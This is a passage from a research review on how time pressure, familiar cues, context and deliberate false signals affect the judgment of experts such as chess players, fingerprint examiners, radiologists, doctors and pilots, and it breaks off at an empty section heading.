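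Their measure, *expected blunder per move*, has no threshold, so it counts small errors as well as large ones. This addresses Gobet's complaint about gross mistakes. The program Fritz 9 calculated how many pawns worse each move was than the best alternative. Vidulich and Tsang added up these losses and divided by the number of moves scored. For example, a player scores 0.20 if 40 of 50 moves are the best available and the other ten are each one pawn worse than the best.

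| | Standard | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were errors | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| The same, winners only | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| The same, losers only | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The grandmasters made more and larger errors in blitz than in slower games, so their expected blunder per move almost doubled. It was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 grandmasters. At both speeds, losers had a much higher expected blunder than winners, so the measure does reflect mistakes that decide games.

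Fritz did not score standard opening moves, which grandmasters know best and can play quickly without harm, so the loss over a whole game would be smaller than the table suggests. The measure also treats an error in a hopeless position the same as an error in a level one. Players may have taken more risks in the blitz event or cared less about it, though it would take a lot of carelessness to nearly double the average among players this good. The study included no weaker players, so it can't show whether time pressure hurts grandmasters less than other people.

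### Fast by choice and fast by force

In their second study, Vidulich and Tsang examined the difference between choosing to decide quickly and having to. They used 11 world chess championship matches between Botvinnik, Smyslov, Tal, Petrosian, Spassky, Karpov and Kasparov, all of whom were champions at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for his first 40 moves and could spend them as he liked. Published reports gave the time used after each move, mostly in whole minutes.

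The champions played their openings quickly, then spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20 and less than two minutes a move on moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline. Their expected blunder per move rose as they sped up after move 20 and fell again when they slowed down after the deadline.

Vidulich and Tsang then separated out the fast moves, those made without the clock visibly advancing a minute. For most of the game, the champions' fast moves were better than their slow ones. The champions thought longest about the hardest positions, so this doesn't mean that thinking did any harm. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) reports the same pattern among professionals and offers a similar explanation, that experts quickly see both the best continuation and which positions need more thought.

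The pattern reversed between moves 36 and 40, when the fast moves were worse than the slow ones. Fast moves were also clearly worse when the player had five minutes or less before the deadline than when he had more. So the champions played well when they chose to move fast, but not when a shortage of time forced them to. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* supports this with a larger set of games, in which moves made under greater time pressure were worse than others that took equally long.

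A deceiver who invents a deadline is trying to turn the first kind of fast decision into the second. It isn't clear from the matches whether an invented deadline would work on a champion, because the champion who played them had a real deadline and could see the clock.

The main reason to be careful with the details, which Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge, is that a chess player can think during his opponent's turn. If he correctly guesses the reply and works out his answer while he waits, he can play a good move instantly, and it will look like intuition. Vidulich and Tsang suggest having people play against a computer that replies at once, so that they can think only during their own turns. The same problem affects the blitz comparison, since a grandmaster in blitz loses most of his opponent's thinking time as well as his own.

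A "fast" move could also have taken up to a minute, which is eight times the average for a blitz move and long enough for some calculation. Players tend to run short of time in complicated games, so their fast moves may have come in harder positions. Adjournment may also explain the recovery after move 40. Organisers in that era usually adjourned unfinished championship games after the first session, so the players could study the position overnight with their assistants. The blitz results at Wijk aan Zee support the same conclusion and are not open to the objections about difficulty and adjournment.

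### Fingerprints in two seconds

In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) tested 20 examiners from Australian police forces and 20 students with no experience. The examiners had an average of 14 years' experience and gave evidence in court. Each person saw pairs of fingerprints for either two or 60 seconds and said whether they came from the same finger. A third of the pairs matched, a third were prints from different people that a search program had rated as similar, and a third were prints from different people paired at random.

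The examiners were right 87% of the time overall and the students 64%, with the examiners notably better on pairs that only looked alike. Most of the examiners disliked the experiment and said they could not match prints accurately after such a brief look, but they were wrong. Still, longer viewing raised the examiners' accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and the students' by only 6.8. The averages imply that the examiners went from roughly 77% to 96%, and the students from roughly 61% to 68%.

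Examiners given two seconds were therefore more accurate than students given a minute. But cutting the time reduced the examiners' accuracy more than the students', the opposite of the usual prediction. This is partly because the students' accuracy had little room to fall. Two thirds of the pairs did not match, so answering "no match" every time would have scored 67%, about what the students scored with a full minute. The examiners had a skill that they could use in the extra 58 seconds. Thompson and Tangen conclude that fast, non-analytic processing explains much of the examiners' advantage but is not enough for their best performance.

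The experiment limited how long people could look at a print but set no deadline for answering, so an examiner could keep thinking about the print after it vanished.

### One second to pass, drive or shoot

In *The impact of time pressure on decision-making and visual search characteristics*, Guo and Wang (2025) showed clips from the Chinese professional basketball league to 20 men with a high national ranking as players and 20 with no ranking. Each clip stopped as the player with the ball was about to act, and participants chose whether that player should pass, drive or shoot. They had unlimited time in one condition and one second in the other. Referees, coaches and postgraduate students of basketball had decided which answers were correct.

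The ranked players were faster and more accurate than the unranked players in both conditions. Under time pressure both groups became significantly less accurate, and the unranked players' accuracy fell further. Guo and Wang's analysis shows a clear drop in the experts' accuracy, although they write in the abstract that experts "maintained high decision accuracy", which could suggest no loss. The abstract and the results are also inconsistent about whether the experts' eyes moved more or less than the novices', so the paper should be read with caution.

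Time pressure reduced experts' accuracy less than novices' in the basketball study, but more than novices' in the fingerprint study. This may be because basketball players practise deciding within a second, while fingerprint examiners normally take as long as they need.

### Still better, and still worse off

People who write about expert intuition often conflate the claim that experts still beat novices when both are rushed with the claim that experts perform as well rushed as unrushed. The fingerprint and basketball experiments support the first claim and contradict the second. Burns's tournament results also support the first, since the higher-rated players still tended to finish ahead, but they don't test the second. Vidulich and Tsang's results for grandmasters bear only on the second claim, which they contradict. Only Calderwood, Klein and Crandall's result directly supports the second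 claim, and their study was limited by having just three masters and using insensitive ratings.

Chunking theory and template theory don't depend on the second claim. They predict that experts will lose less accuracy than novices, and the evidence is mixed. The basketball study supports this prediction, as does Burns's finding that blitz narrows the differences among strong players less than those among weak ones. The fingerprint study contradicts it, and so does *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which found that extra time gave higher-rated chess players a greater relative benefit.

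Whether stronger or weaker players gain more from extra time can depend on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. Suppose extra time cuts a strong player's blunders from 4% of his moves to 2%, and a weak player's from 20% to 15%. This halves the strong player's blunder rate and cuts the weak player's by only a quarter, but the weak player avoids five blunders per 100 moves, compared with the strong player's two. Researchers who use different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions from similar data.

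Time may also matter less than the difficulty of the problem. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, a news report on the same research, reports that one extra bad move among five possible ones raised the error rate about as much as a 600-point drop in rating. Time had almost no effect unless the player had less than ten seconds. This fits poorly with the champions, whose play suffered even with minutes left, but they were playing positions in which it can take minutes to tell a good move from a bad one.

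### Klein's best reply

Vidulich and Tsang conclude that their results are "inconsistent with the assertion that intuitive processes are the primary basis for expertise". They name Klein among those who make this assertion, quoting his 2015 statement that experienced people rarely choose among several options and usually find an effective one first.

Klein has a good answer, drawn mostly from his own recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert who has time checks his first idea by mental simulation. A player does this when he looks ahead, sees a flaw and turns to another move, and the model predicts that he will play worse without time to do it. Moxley's players dropped most of their first ideas in difficult positions, so they may have been doing what the model describes. Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge that none of the studies they reviewed equates deliberation with comparing every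 alternative.

He could add that a chess program measures how far a move falls short of the best one, whereas his experts look for an option that works. Small inaccuracies matter to grandmasters because their opponents are nearly as good as they are and punish them, but a fire commander who sends his crew in by the second-best door may put the fire out just as well. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) also offers some support from outside chess. In its experiments on basketball and on spotting fake designer handbags, intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the subject well.

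This reply successfully defends the model, but not the stronger claims people have based on it. An average error of 1.45 pawns is more than a small inaccuracy. If checking the first idea makes this much difference to the best players in the world, checking is part of their expertise, and training people only to recognise typical cases will leave it out.

### From the chessboard to fires and cockpits

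Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition are regular cues and good feedback, and chess meets both unusually well. Players can see every piece, soon find out who won, and can review their moves with a program afterwards. Fire commanders get much poorer feedback. If grandmasters lose accuracy when they rely on recognition alone, fire commanders probably do too.

However, an ordinary house fire probably resembles earlier house fires more closely than move 30 of a championship game resembles any earlier position, so a commander may face fewer problems that recognition can't solve. A chess position also stays the same while the player thinks, whereas a fire grows. A commander who waits may lose the option he was considering, but he may also learn something, as the commander at the plastics factory did by watching whether the smoke changed colour. Having to act at once can therefore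 deprive a commander of evidence as well as time to think. Nobody has measured how these effects balance out, so we can't estimate the loss of accuracy at a fire from the loss in chess.

Vidulich and Tsang cite a cockpit example, the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. Captain Sullenberger had less than four minutes between the bird strike and the landing. The recordings and later interviews show that he considered several options, and he had never practised a water landing in a simulator. This is good evidence that an expert can deliberate in a few minutes, but not of how often such deliberation succeeds, because people remember the case for its good outcome.

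Surgeons can often give themselves more time to think. Moulton and colleagues (2010) found that when surgeons reached a difficult part of an operation or met something unexpected, they slowed down or stopped, turned off the music and asked their colleagues to stop talking. The champions similarly slowed down in the middle of the game, spending more than six minutes a move. Sullenberger could not gain time this way, and neither can a commander whose crew is standing on a weakening roof.

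## Experiments in which familiar cues mislead experts

Experts can make mistakes even with plenty of time if a familiar feature of a problem suggests the wrong answer. Psychologists have tested this on firefighters, chess players, fingerprint examiners and doctors. The experts in these experiments didn't face an opponent who gained from their mistakes, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception.

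### A back-burn and a bushfire

A bushfire spreads faster uphill and faster with the wind. If the wind blows down the slope, the two have opposing effects, and the stronger effect determines which way the fire spreads. Suppose a slope has the same effect as a 10 km/h wind. A fire on it will spread uphill against a downhill wind of 5 km/h, but downhill with one of 20 km/h.

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, asked experts to predict the spread of simulated bushfires. The experts were usually accurate but made large errors when wind and slope were opposed. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, had already mentioned findings of a similar weakness, that expert firefighters sometimes give too little weight to terrain.

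In a second experiment, some fires were labelled *back-burns*, which firefighters light in the path of an advancing fire to starve it of fuel, and others were labelled as fires to be controlled. Wind and slope affect both kinds of fire in the same way. But the experts expected a fire to climb against the wind if it was labelled a back-burn, and expected an identical fire to run downhill if it was labelled as one to be controlled. Novices' predictions did not depend on the label. The experts were right under one label and wrong under the other, so they had the knowledge they needed but didn't always use it.

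Their mistake came from rules that usually work. Crews light back-burns only in light winds, when the slope tends to determine which way the fire spreads. Most fires that need controlling burn in strong winds, when the wind determines the direction. An expert who has learned to expect back-burns to follow the slope and other fires to follow the wind will usually be right. Lewandowsky and Kirsner suggest that expertise may consist partly of separate, sometimes contradictory pieces of knowledge, and that the context determines which piece the expert uses. Many researchers had assumed that an expert's knowledge forms an integrated whole.

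Under template theory, experts can fill in details they haven't inspected with the usual ones. More surprisingly, these experts predicted as if the usual conditions applied even though they had information about the wind and the slope.

The novices could have been consistent without having good judgment. Someone who always predicts that a fire will follow the wind will ignore the label, but will also be wrong whenever the slope determines the fire's direction. Partitioning also does not require years of experience. In later laboratory work, Lewandowsky and others taught non-experts how a downhill wind affects the speed of a fire on a slope. As the wind picks up, a climbing fire slows until wind and slope balance, then turns and runs downhill faster and faster. The learners mostly saw the first half of this curve with the label "back-burn" and the second half with the label "to-be-controlled".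 When they had to predict speeds they had not seen, their predictions were much like those of people who had only ever learned the half that went with the label.

In further experiments with abstract shapes, people who learned the task quickly and became very good at it did not partition their knowledge. The bushfire experts therefore probably erred because they had learned a hard task in pieces. The novices did not make this error because they had not yet learned the pieces.

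### A good move that hides a better one

Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, roughly "mental set", for what happens when a familiar solution stops someone from finding a better one. In 1942 Abraham Luchins taught people a method for measuring out water with jugs. He then gave them problems that also had a shorter solution, and over 80% missed it. On a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not learned the first method.

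People who have solved five jug problems are not experts, but in 1990 Pertti Saariluoma found that a familiar solution can also keep chess players from finding a better one. He gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one, and they chose the better one only 11% of the time. Six other players of matching strength saw similar positions in which he had moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the better one 69% of the time.

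Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested the same idea with stronger players. In their main position, White could force checkmate in two ways. One was a five-move "smothered mate", a trick taught to all young players in which White gives up the queen so that the black king's own pieces block its escape. The other was less well known but took only three moves. The researchers gave 34 experts unlimited time to find the shortest win. Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. A further 24 club players saw only this second version.

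| Level (average rating) | Found the shorter mate when the familiar one was also possible | Found it when the familiar one was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster (2554) | 100% | not tested |
| International master (2443) | 50% | 100% |
| Master (2305) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master (2129) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club player (1895) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B club player (1677) | not tested | 13% |
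| Class C club player (1506) | not tested | 0% |

All the experts noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who found one typically took another seven to ten seconds, while the others typically searched for eight or nine seconds before giving the smothered mate as their answer. There was no time limit, so lack of time can't explain the failure. The experts who failed already had a good answer and no sign that it was worth looking any longer.

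Other experts did not expect this result. The researchers showed both solutions to 12 strong players, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate. One commented that no master would miss it.

Bilalić and colleagues estimated the effect at about 600 rating points, because masters with the distraction did about as well as class B players without it. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below his opponent can expect to score only 3%. That figure exaggerates the practical effect, since the distracted masters still found a forced checkmate and would have won a real game two moves later.

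The second experiment is more informative because playing the familiar move instead of the better one could matter. In it, 36 other experts had five minutes to find the best move in each position. Across four positions, international masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Everyone who missed it found it once the familiar move was no longer possible.

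The strongest players did well partly because the better move was sometimes the first they thought of, and partly because they were more likely to find it later when it wasn't. In three of the four positions, some players saw the better move at once and others didn't. Among those who didn't, the international masters and grandmasters went on to find it in 11 cases out of 12, the masters in 13 out of 24 and the candidate masters in 11 out of 32. These second looks were also short, with a median of about 22 seconds or less in every group, although the players had five minutes.

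In the third experiment, a familiar warning sign instead kept players from a good plan. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 specialists in one line of play, including five grandmasters, a position in which a standard plan works, and then one in which a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails. Everyone solved both. In a third position the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan work again. Given ten minutes, four of the grandmasters found it and the other eight players did not. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. The bishop had been a valid reason to reject it a few minutes earlier, and they did not work out that the knight's new position had changed this.

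### Where the eyes go

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded eye movements to find out why chess players miss a better move after finding a familiar one. One group of candidate masters saw a position with both a smothered mate and a shorter mate, and another saw a version without the smothered mate. Everyone in the second group found the shorter mate, but no one in the first did. Players in the first group said they were looking for a better move, but they kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one.

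*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) proposes that a recognised pattern directs a player's attention to whatever is relevant to that pattern, so that he finds more evidence for his first idea and less for any other while believing that he is searching with an open mind. The old idea still interfered after it had stopped working. Players who went straight to the version without the smothered mate solved it in 37 seconds on average, while those who had first seen the version with it took 78 seconds, even though they already knew the position.

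The chess players' eye movements suggest how knowing which cues to watch can keep an expert from noticing others. This is a problem for the advice that experts should use spare time to check their judgments. A fire commander who takes a second look at a building, for example, may look at the same window.

None of these experiments compared experts with beginners on the same distracting position. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, came closer by testing 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 "novices" who were active club players without a rating. Everyone had up to three minutes per position. Four positions each seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere on the board.

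In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it, and these players kept looking at the corner where that move was throughout. The nine experts who found one of the best moves gradually looked away from that corner.

In the other three positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. No expert played it, and most novices avoided it too. The experts looked at the tempting corner within about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.7 for the novices, so the experts seem to have noticed the move sooner and still rejected it.

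A familiar pattern misled these experts only when acting on it gave a decent result. They rejected it when calculating a few moves ahead revealed a disaster. Chess players can make this check because every piece is in view, but a firefighter may be unable to see the fact that would expose a mistake, for example because it is behind a wall.

### Do experts ever do worse than beginners?

Several older studies seem to show experts doing worse than less experienced people, and Bilalić and colleagues review them sceptically. In one, expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes to the game's rules, though they still played better overall. In another, waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, but a more controlled study found the opposite. In a third, people who knew a lot about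 baseball did worse on a word-association test when their knowledge suggested a wrong answer.

Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were working outside their expertise. A bridge expert is not an expert in a game with new rules, and serving drinks is a different skill from judging angles. This is a sound objection to the claim that experts are inflexible at their own work, but it matters less for deception, because a deceiver might try to get an expert to apply his knowledge just outside the area where it works.

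Less skilled players were also misled by the chess positions. The researchers tried the position with two mates on some players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them missed the shorter mate. The grandmasters, who had the most experience of smothered mates, were the only group in which everyone found it.

### Fingerprints with a story attached

Whether two fingerprints match depends only on the prints, so it shouldn't matter what the examiner has heard about the case.

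In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave five examiners pairs of fingerprints that the same examiners had declared to be matches in real cases, but described each pair as the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The examiners could use their usual lab facilities. According to the British Psychological Society, only one still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one said it was impossible to decide.

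Five people is a very small sample, and the study had no novices. Nor did it have a control group who saw the old prints again without a story. This matters because examiners sometimes change their minds anyway, as *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* points out. But ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation. Even if examiners reversed one decision in five for no reason, the chance that at least four out of five would do so is

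5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%. The real chance could be higher if the pairs were unusually difficult.

The story was extreme, because an examiner who hears that the FBI made a notorious mistake with these two prints has almost been told the answer. He may have changed his decision because he trusted what he was told, as a fire commander might trust a false inventory, and not because he recognized a familiar pattern. The study shows that context can change an expert's conclusion, but not that it did so through recognition.

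Less dramatic stories have had smaller effects. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own previous judgments when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. That rate is low enough that ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changes.

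Context seems to matter most when the evidence is unclear. The National Institute of Justice's *Does contextual information affect expert opinions* (2006) summarises work by Dror in which emotional context made people more likely to see a match between ambiguous prints, but had no effect when the prints clearly didn't match. Context can also affect whether examiners judge a crime-scene print good enough to use at all. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* that examiners were more inclined to call a print usable when they saw it next to a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

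*Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) provides the most useful comparison with novices. The experiment imitated the check that a second examiner makes of the first one's conclusion in many laboratories. One group of specialists received no context, a second received a report that prompted a conclusion, and a third believed that they were checking the work of an internationally recognised expert, who had supplied his conclusions and some details of the case. A similar experiment with laypeople followed.

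The context affected both specialists and laypeople, but the laypeople more. It made the specialists in the two biased groups more cautious and did not draw them toward the suggested answer. They gave fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones than the group with no context, and were especially reluctant to declare a match. They may have suspected a trick, or the prestige of the first examiner may have made them more careful.

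Researchers have since found similar influences beyond fingerprints. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one DNA study, analysts' opinions about the same mixed sample differed depending on whether they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. So many studies make it hard to dismiss the original finding as a chance result from only five examiners. They don't establish how often context changes the outcome of real cases, or whether experts are more easily swayed than other people.

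### The gorilla in the lung scan

An expert searching for one thing can miss something else in plain view. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers watch a film of people passing a basketball and count the passes, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe adapted this for radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans of the lungs for nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images.

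Twenty of 24 radiologists searching CT scans for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into some of the images. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye-tracking showed that 12 of the 20 looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark and nodules are bright, so a radiologist looking for bright spots had reason to ignore dark shapes.

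The radiologists still did better than untrained people. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices to whom Drew and colleagues gave the same task saw the gorilla. It also cites a study in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the original film. These findings contradict the usual retelling, in which the radiologists missed the gorilla because of their expertise.

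But in the paper's own experiment, fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in one of the prints they were comparing. The analysts were probably better at ignoring whatever didn't help them compare the prints, which is a strength in their job unless what they ignore matters.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on radiologists. Unlike the gorilla, some of the unexpected objects in these papers were clinically important, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes a related problem, that noticing one abnormality in an image can make a radiologist less likely to notice others. This resembles the chess players' failure to find another good answer after they had found one.

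These are errors of omission. The gorilla didn't resemble a nodule or prompt a wrong diagnosis. The experiment is better evidence of what a deceiver could hide from an expert than of what he could make the expert believe.

### When the computer is wrong

Doctors increasingly see a computer's opinion alongside the evidence. A wrong opinion can mislead them just as a wrong label on a fire can, and it carries more authority because the system is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow such advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

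Researchers first studied whether doctors accept a single wrong suggestion from an AI, and have since turned to whether doctors can learn from experience that the suggestions are wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

People tend to see a causal link when the supposed cause and the outcome are both common, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose an AI recommends a drug that does nothing. A doctor gives it to 80 of 100 patients, and 60 of those 80 recover. Of the 20 who don't get it, 15 recover. The recovery rate is 75% either way, but the doctor has seen 60 apparent successes and only five untreated patients who stayed ill. To learn that the AI is wrong, he has to compare the two rates, and he may have given the drug to so many patients because the AI recommended it.

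Wrong advice can spoil the feedback a doctor learns from, because a doctor who follows it sees few of the cases that could prove it wrong.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes that experts often have advantages, such as faster access to relevant knowledge and better filtering of irrelevant information. The study tested physicians because they might still judge causes much as everyone else does. Its finding fits that view, but does not suggest that medical training makes people more gullible about computers.

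It is also unclear whether recognition causes these errors. A doctor may follow a computer's wrong advice because it fits a disease pattern he knows, or because he trusts the computer more than his own judgment. A study that records only whether he followed the advice can't show which reason he had. The difference matters because in the first case he needs to look at evidence that doesn't fit the pattern, and in the second he needs to know how often the computer is wrong.

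### The price of knowing more

An expert's knowledge can lead him to do worse than a novice on the same problem, or worse than he would have done without the misleading cue. People who write about the dangers of expertise tend to cite evidence of the second effect as if it were evidence of the first.

There is little good evidence of the first kind from experts doing their own work. The clearest case is the bushfire study, where the label changed the experts' predictions but not the novices', though the experts may still have been more accurate overall. The fingerprint analysts who missed the large gorilla are another case, but the gorilla was irrelevant to their task.

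The chess experiments are strong evidence of the second kind. Most of the masters missed the shorter mate when the distraction was present, though the same players all found it when the distraction was absent. In a sense this error also comes from expertise, since someone who has never heard of a smothered mate can't get stuck on one. But such a person is unlikely to find the better move either, and among players who do know the pattern, the more skilled are less likely to get stuck on it. Experts who have learned the common pattern but not its exceptions may be in the worst position, and candidate masters fit that description better than grandmasters do.

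The other findings look more like limits that everyone shares. Context affected laypeople more than it affected fingerprint specialists. Novices missed the gorilla in the lung scans more often than radiologists did. Like other people, physicians had trouble learning that an AI was wrong.

Familiar cues can probably mislead experts even without time pressure. The chess players had anything from three minutes to unlimited time, and many stopped after a few seconds of further search. Time pressure may well make the problem worse, as the Recognition/Metacognition model implies, but none of the main experiments compared the same task with and without a deadline, so they can't show by how much.

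These experiments also can't show how often a deceiver would succeed. Bilalić and colleagues could choose positions they expected to work, place every piece themselves and count on the players to take the problem seriously. A deceiver has to guess which pattern the target knows, present a false cue and hide the true ones. The target may also have been warned, or have a colleague who checks. On the other hand, a deceiver can wait for a good moment and try several targets, whereas an experimenter usually has to test everyone under the same conditions.

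To measure a deceiver's success, researchers also have to decide in advance what he is trying to make the expert do, and then count how often the expert does it. Counting errors is not enough, because a wrong answer may not be the one the deceiver wants. Three of Dror's five examiners switched to "no match" and one to "can't decide". Either result might suit a guilty suspect, but neither would help a corrupt detective who wanted to frame someone. In the 2009 experiment, the specialists who grew cautious made fewer errors, but if the prints came from the same finger, their reluctance to say so is what a criminal would hope for.

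## Experiments in which someone tries to deceive experts

Researchers have also deceived experts in experiments by setting off false alarms for pilots, showing radiologists fake tumours, and having professional hackers attack a network full of decoys.

### False signals in the cockpit

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly half-hour trips in a simulator. All were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had been before moving to larger Airbus aircraft, and the captains had a median of 19 years in commercial flying. After one normal flight, each pilot flew three more, and the researchers simulated a *spoofing* attack on a different system in each. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver or instrument accepts as genuine. The imaginary attacker wanted to disrupt the flights rather than crash them, so an attack succeeded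 whenever a pilot abandoned a landing, made a needless manoeuvre or turned back.

On one flight the researchers falsified the *glideslope*, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway at a steady angle. The false signal led to the far end of the runway, so a pilot who followed it was about 107 metres too high. The aircraft came down at a normal rate and no alarm sounded, but all 30 pilots still noticed a problem before landing. Four corrected their height by eye and landed. The other 26 abandoned the approach at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute to go. Many said everything had seemed fine until they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether an aircraft is too high.

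Nine of the 26 then switched to satellite navigation, eight kept only the part of the landing system that lines the aircraft up with the runway, six landed by eye, and three used other radio or radar guidance. Twenty-three of the 26 landed on the second attempt.

On another flight, an alarm went off at about 500 feet, roughly 45 seconds before touchdown, warning the pilots that they were about to hit the ground. Twenty pilots climbed away, most of them within 100 feet of the alarm, and described this as automatic. The other ten landed. Seven of them had judged the alarm false, and five of those seven said the good weather let them ignore it. When the alarm went off again on the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots who had climbed away switched it off, eight landed with it sounding, and one climbed away again and switched it off on the third approach.

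The third false signal came from the collision warning system, which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. They must obey within seconds. The researchers invented up to ten approaching aircraft per flight, and all but one pilot obeyed every instruction for as long as the system gave them. On average they obeyed between four and five before they turned the system down or off, although some said they get at most one a year at work. By the end, 15 pilots had set it to give warnings without instructions, 11 had switched it off, and four had left it unchanged. Six pilots also made extra manoeuvres to avoid the invented aircraft, and two flew back to where they had started.

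In the abstract on the conference's website, Smith and colleagues say that pilots switched off the affected safety system in 38% of cases. This matches the count from 60 flights, in which 12 pilots switched off the terrain alarm and 11 switched off the collision system. They couldn't switch off the glideslope, which comes from the ground, but 25 of the 26 who abandoned the approach said they would not trust it again on that flight.

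### When the right response suits the attacker

Climbing away from a terrain alarm is usually the right thing to do, although here it gave the attacker what he wanted. By Smith and colleagues' estimates, the extra fuel for a missed landing and a second approach in a Boeing 737 costs about $216. If a crash costs $500 million, climbing is worth it whenever the chance of a genuine alarm is more than about one in 2.3 million. Delays and the risks of a steep climb raise that threshold, but it remains very low. Only a pilot who is certain of his position can safely ignore the alarm, and the usual procedure allows him to ignore it near the airport.

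An attacker who knows the procedure for responding to an alarm can therefore exploit even a pilot who follows it correctly. Airlines train pilots to follow it immediately, because a genuine alarm leaves no time to think. The more reliably pilots follow it, the better the attacker can predict what they will do.

An attacker can also gain when pilots stop following the system. A pilot who has climbed and dived four times for aircraft that aren't there has good reason to turn it off, since it is distracting him from flying, but then he will get no warning of a real aircraft. None of the 12 pilots who switched off the terrain alarm would have trusted it later in the flight. This did little harm over flat ground in good weather, but it could be dangerous near mountains.

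The experiment shows that false signals can influence experienced pilots' decisions, but it doesn't show that the pilots relied on recognition. They may have matched the alarm to a pattern or simply followed a rule, and a beginner who had memorised the rule might have climbed just as fast. The clearest sign of expertise may be that seven pilots landed because they judged the alarm false, but the experiment included no novices for comparison.

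The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, though not which systems the researchers would falsify or when, so they may have been more suspicious than usual. They also flew alone, with controls not specific to an Airbus, and 26 of the 30 felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up. Still, for each scenario, at least 27 said they would do the same in a real aircraft. The three who would have acted differently after the terrain alarm said they would have climbed away instead of landing, so this deception may work more often in real aircraft than it did in the simulator.

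### Student pilots with a false position

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 student pilots in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor's rating. The researchers falsified the position, heading or speed on some of the cockpit displays. On the first flight, modelled on a real case, students who trusted those displays would head for the wrong airport. On the second, in bad weather, they would line up with the wrong runway. On the third, the indicated speed fell to zero shortly after take-off.

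The students noticed that something was wrong but did not suspect deception. All of them seem to have assumed at first that an instrument or radio had failed, and some then followed the procedure for a fault they didn't have. The advanced students responded after 42 seconds on average, the intermediate ones after 47 and the beginners after 52. The advanced students also spread their attention more evenly over the instruments and were more likely to radio for help when unsure.

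This suggests that experience helps, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies. The researchers report testing the difference in response times against a threshold of 7.71, but the usual threshold for three groups totalling 30 people is about 3.35. They may have run the test on something other than the 30 individual times. They also report that experience affected how well the students coped, but they don't say how many succeeded at each level. A single analyst judged which students showed signs of bias, and Durieux and colleagues rightly treat those results as exploratory.

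Even the advanced students can't stand in for experts. Airline captains are a worry mainly because thousands of uneventful flights may have taught them to trust their instruments, and students have not had those flights. The advanced students reported somewhat more confidence in GPS than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Captains might do even better than the advanced students, about the same, or worse. The students also had no air traffic controller to ask, and the simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a student who looked at it could see where he really was.

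### Reading a feint

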